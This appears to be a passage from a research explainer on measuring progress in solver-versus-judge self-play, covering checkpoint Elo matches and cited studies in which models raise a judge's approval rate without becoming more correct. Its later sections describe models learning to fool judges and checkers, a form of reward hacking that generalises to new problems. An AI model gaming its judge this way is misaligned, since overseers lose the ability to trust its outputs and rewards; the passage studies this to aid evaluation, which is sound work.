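In self-play, a model trains against an opponent that is also learning, so its win rate measures only the difference in skill between them. If the solver wins half of its contests at both the start and the end of training, both sides may have improved equally, or neither may have changed.

Matches between earlier and later checkpoints (saved versions of the model) can distinguish these cases. Suppose both sides gain 100 Elo points during training. The solver then wins as follows:

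| | Against the early critic | Against the late critic |
|---|---|---|
| Early solver | 50% | 36% |
| Late solver | 64% | 50% |

Someone who watched only the current versions play each other would see a 50% win rate throughout. If neither side had changed, all four figures would be 50%. Detecting a win rate of 64% with 80% power takes about 98 contests, but detecting a gain of 10 Elo points between neighbouring checkpoints would take about 9,500. Progress is therefore easier to detect by comparing distant checkpoints.

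Kenton and colleagues matched each checkpoint against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver until about 25%. After those points, the researchers found no consistent progress and no clear cycles. Both sides may have stopped improving, or their gains may have been too small to detect between checkpoints so close together. The solver's accuracy levelled off at about the same time, which supports the first explanation.

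These matches still measure only whether models get better at winning. A later solver could beat an earlier critic more often because it solves more problems, or because it has got better at fooling the judge.

### Fresh questions and known answers

Training selects for whatever raises the win rate, including deception, so a developer should expect a high win rate at the end from both honest and dishonest models. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play raised a judge's approval rate on school mathematics problems from 72% to 94%, while the share of right answers stayed at about 20%. Even if the judge approved every right answer after training, it must also have approved 92% of the wrong ones. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.08, so it is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

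Testing on new problems would not be enough to expose judge hacking, because it works on those too. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge were nearly as high on unseen problems as on training problems, whereas rewards based on known answers dropped much more. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. A developer who checked only the win rate on new problems could therefore mistake a general method of fooling the judge for an ability to solve them.

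Checking a model against known answers to its training questions is not enough either, because it may have learned those particular answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting accuracy alongside the reward and measuring the judge's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Even high accuracy would not establish that a model is honest when a lie would win. Testing that requires questions where the true answer tends to lose.

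Using known answers during training can restore accuracy without making the win rate informative. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten prevented most of the damage in the milder cases, while preventing collapse required it at every second step. But in most cases the model kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and combined it with correct working. The faulty checker eventually approved almost everything, so the model would have had nearly the same win rate whether its answers were right or wrong.
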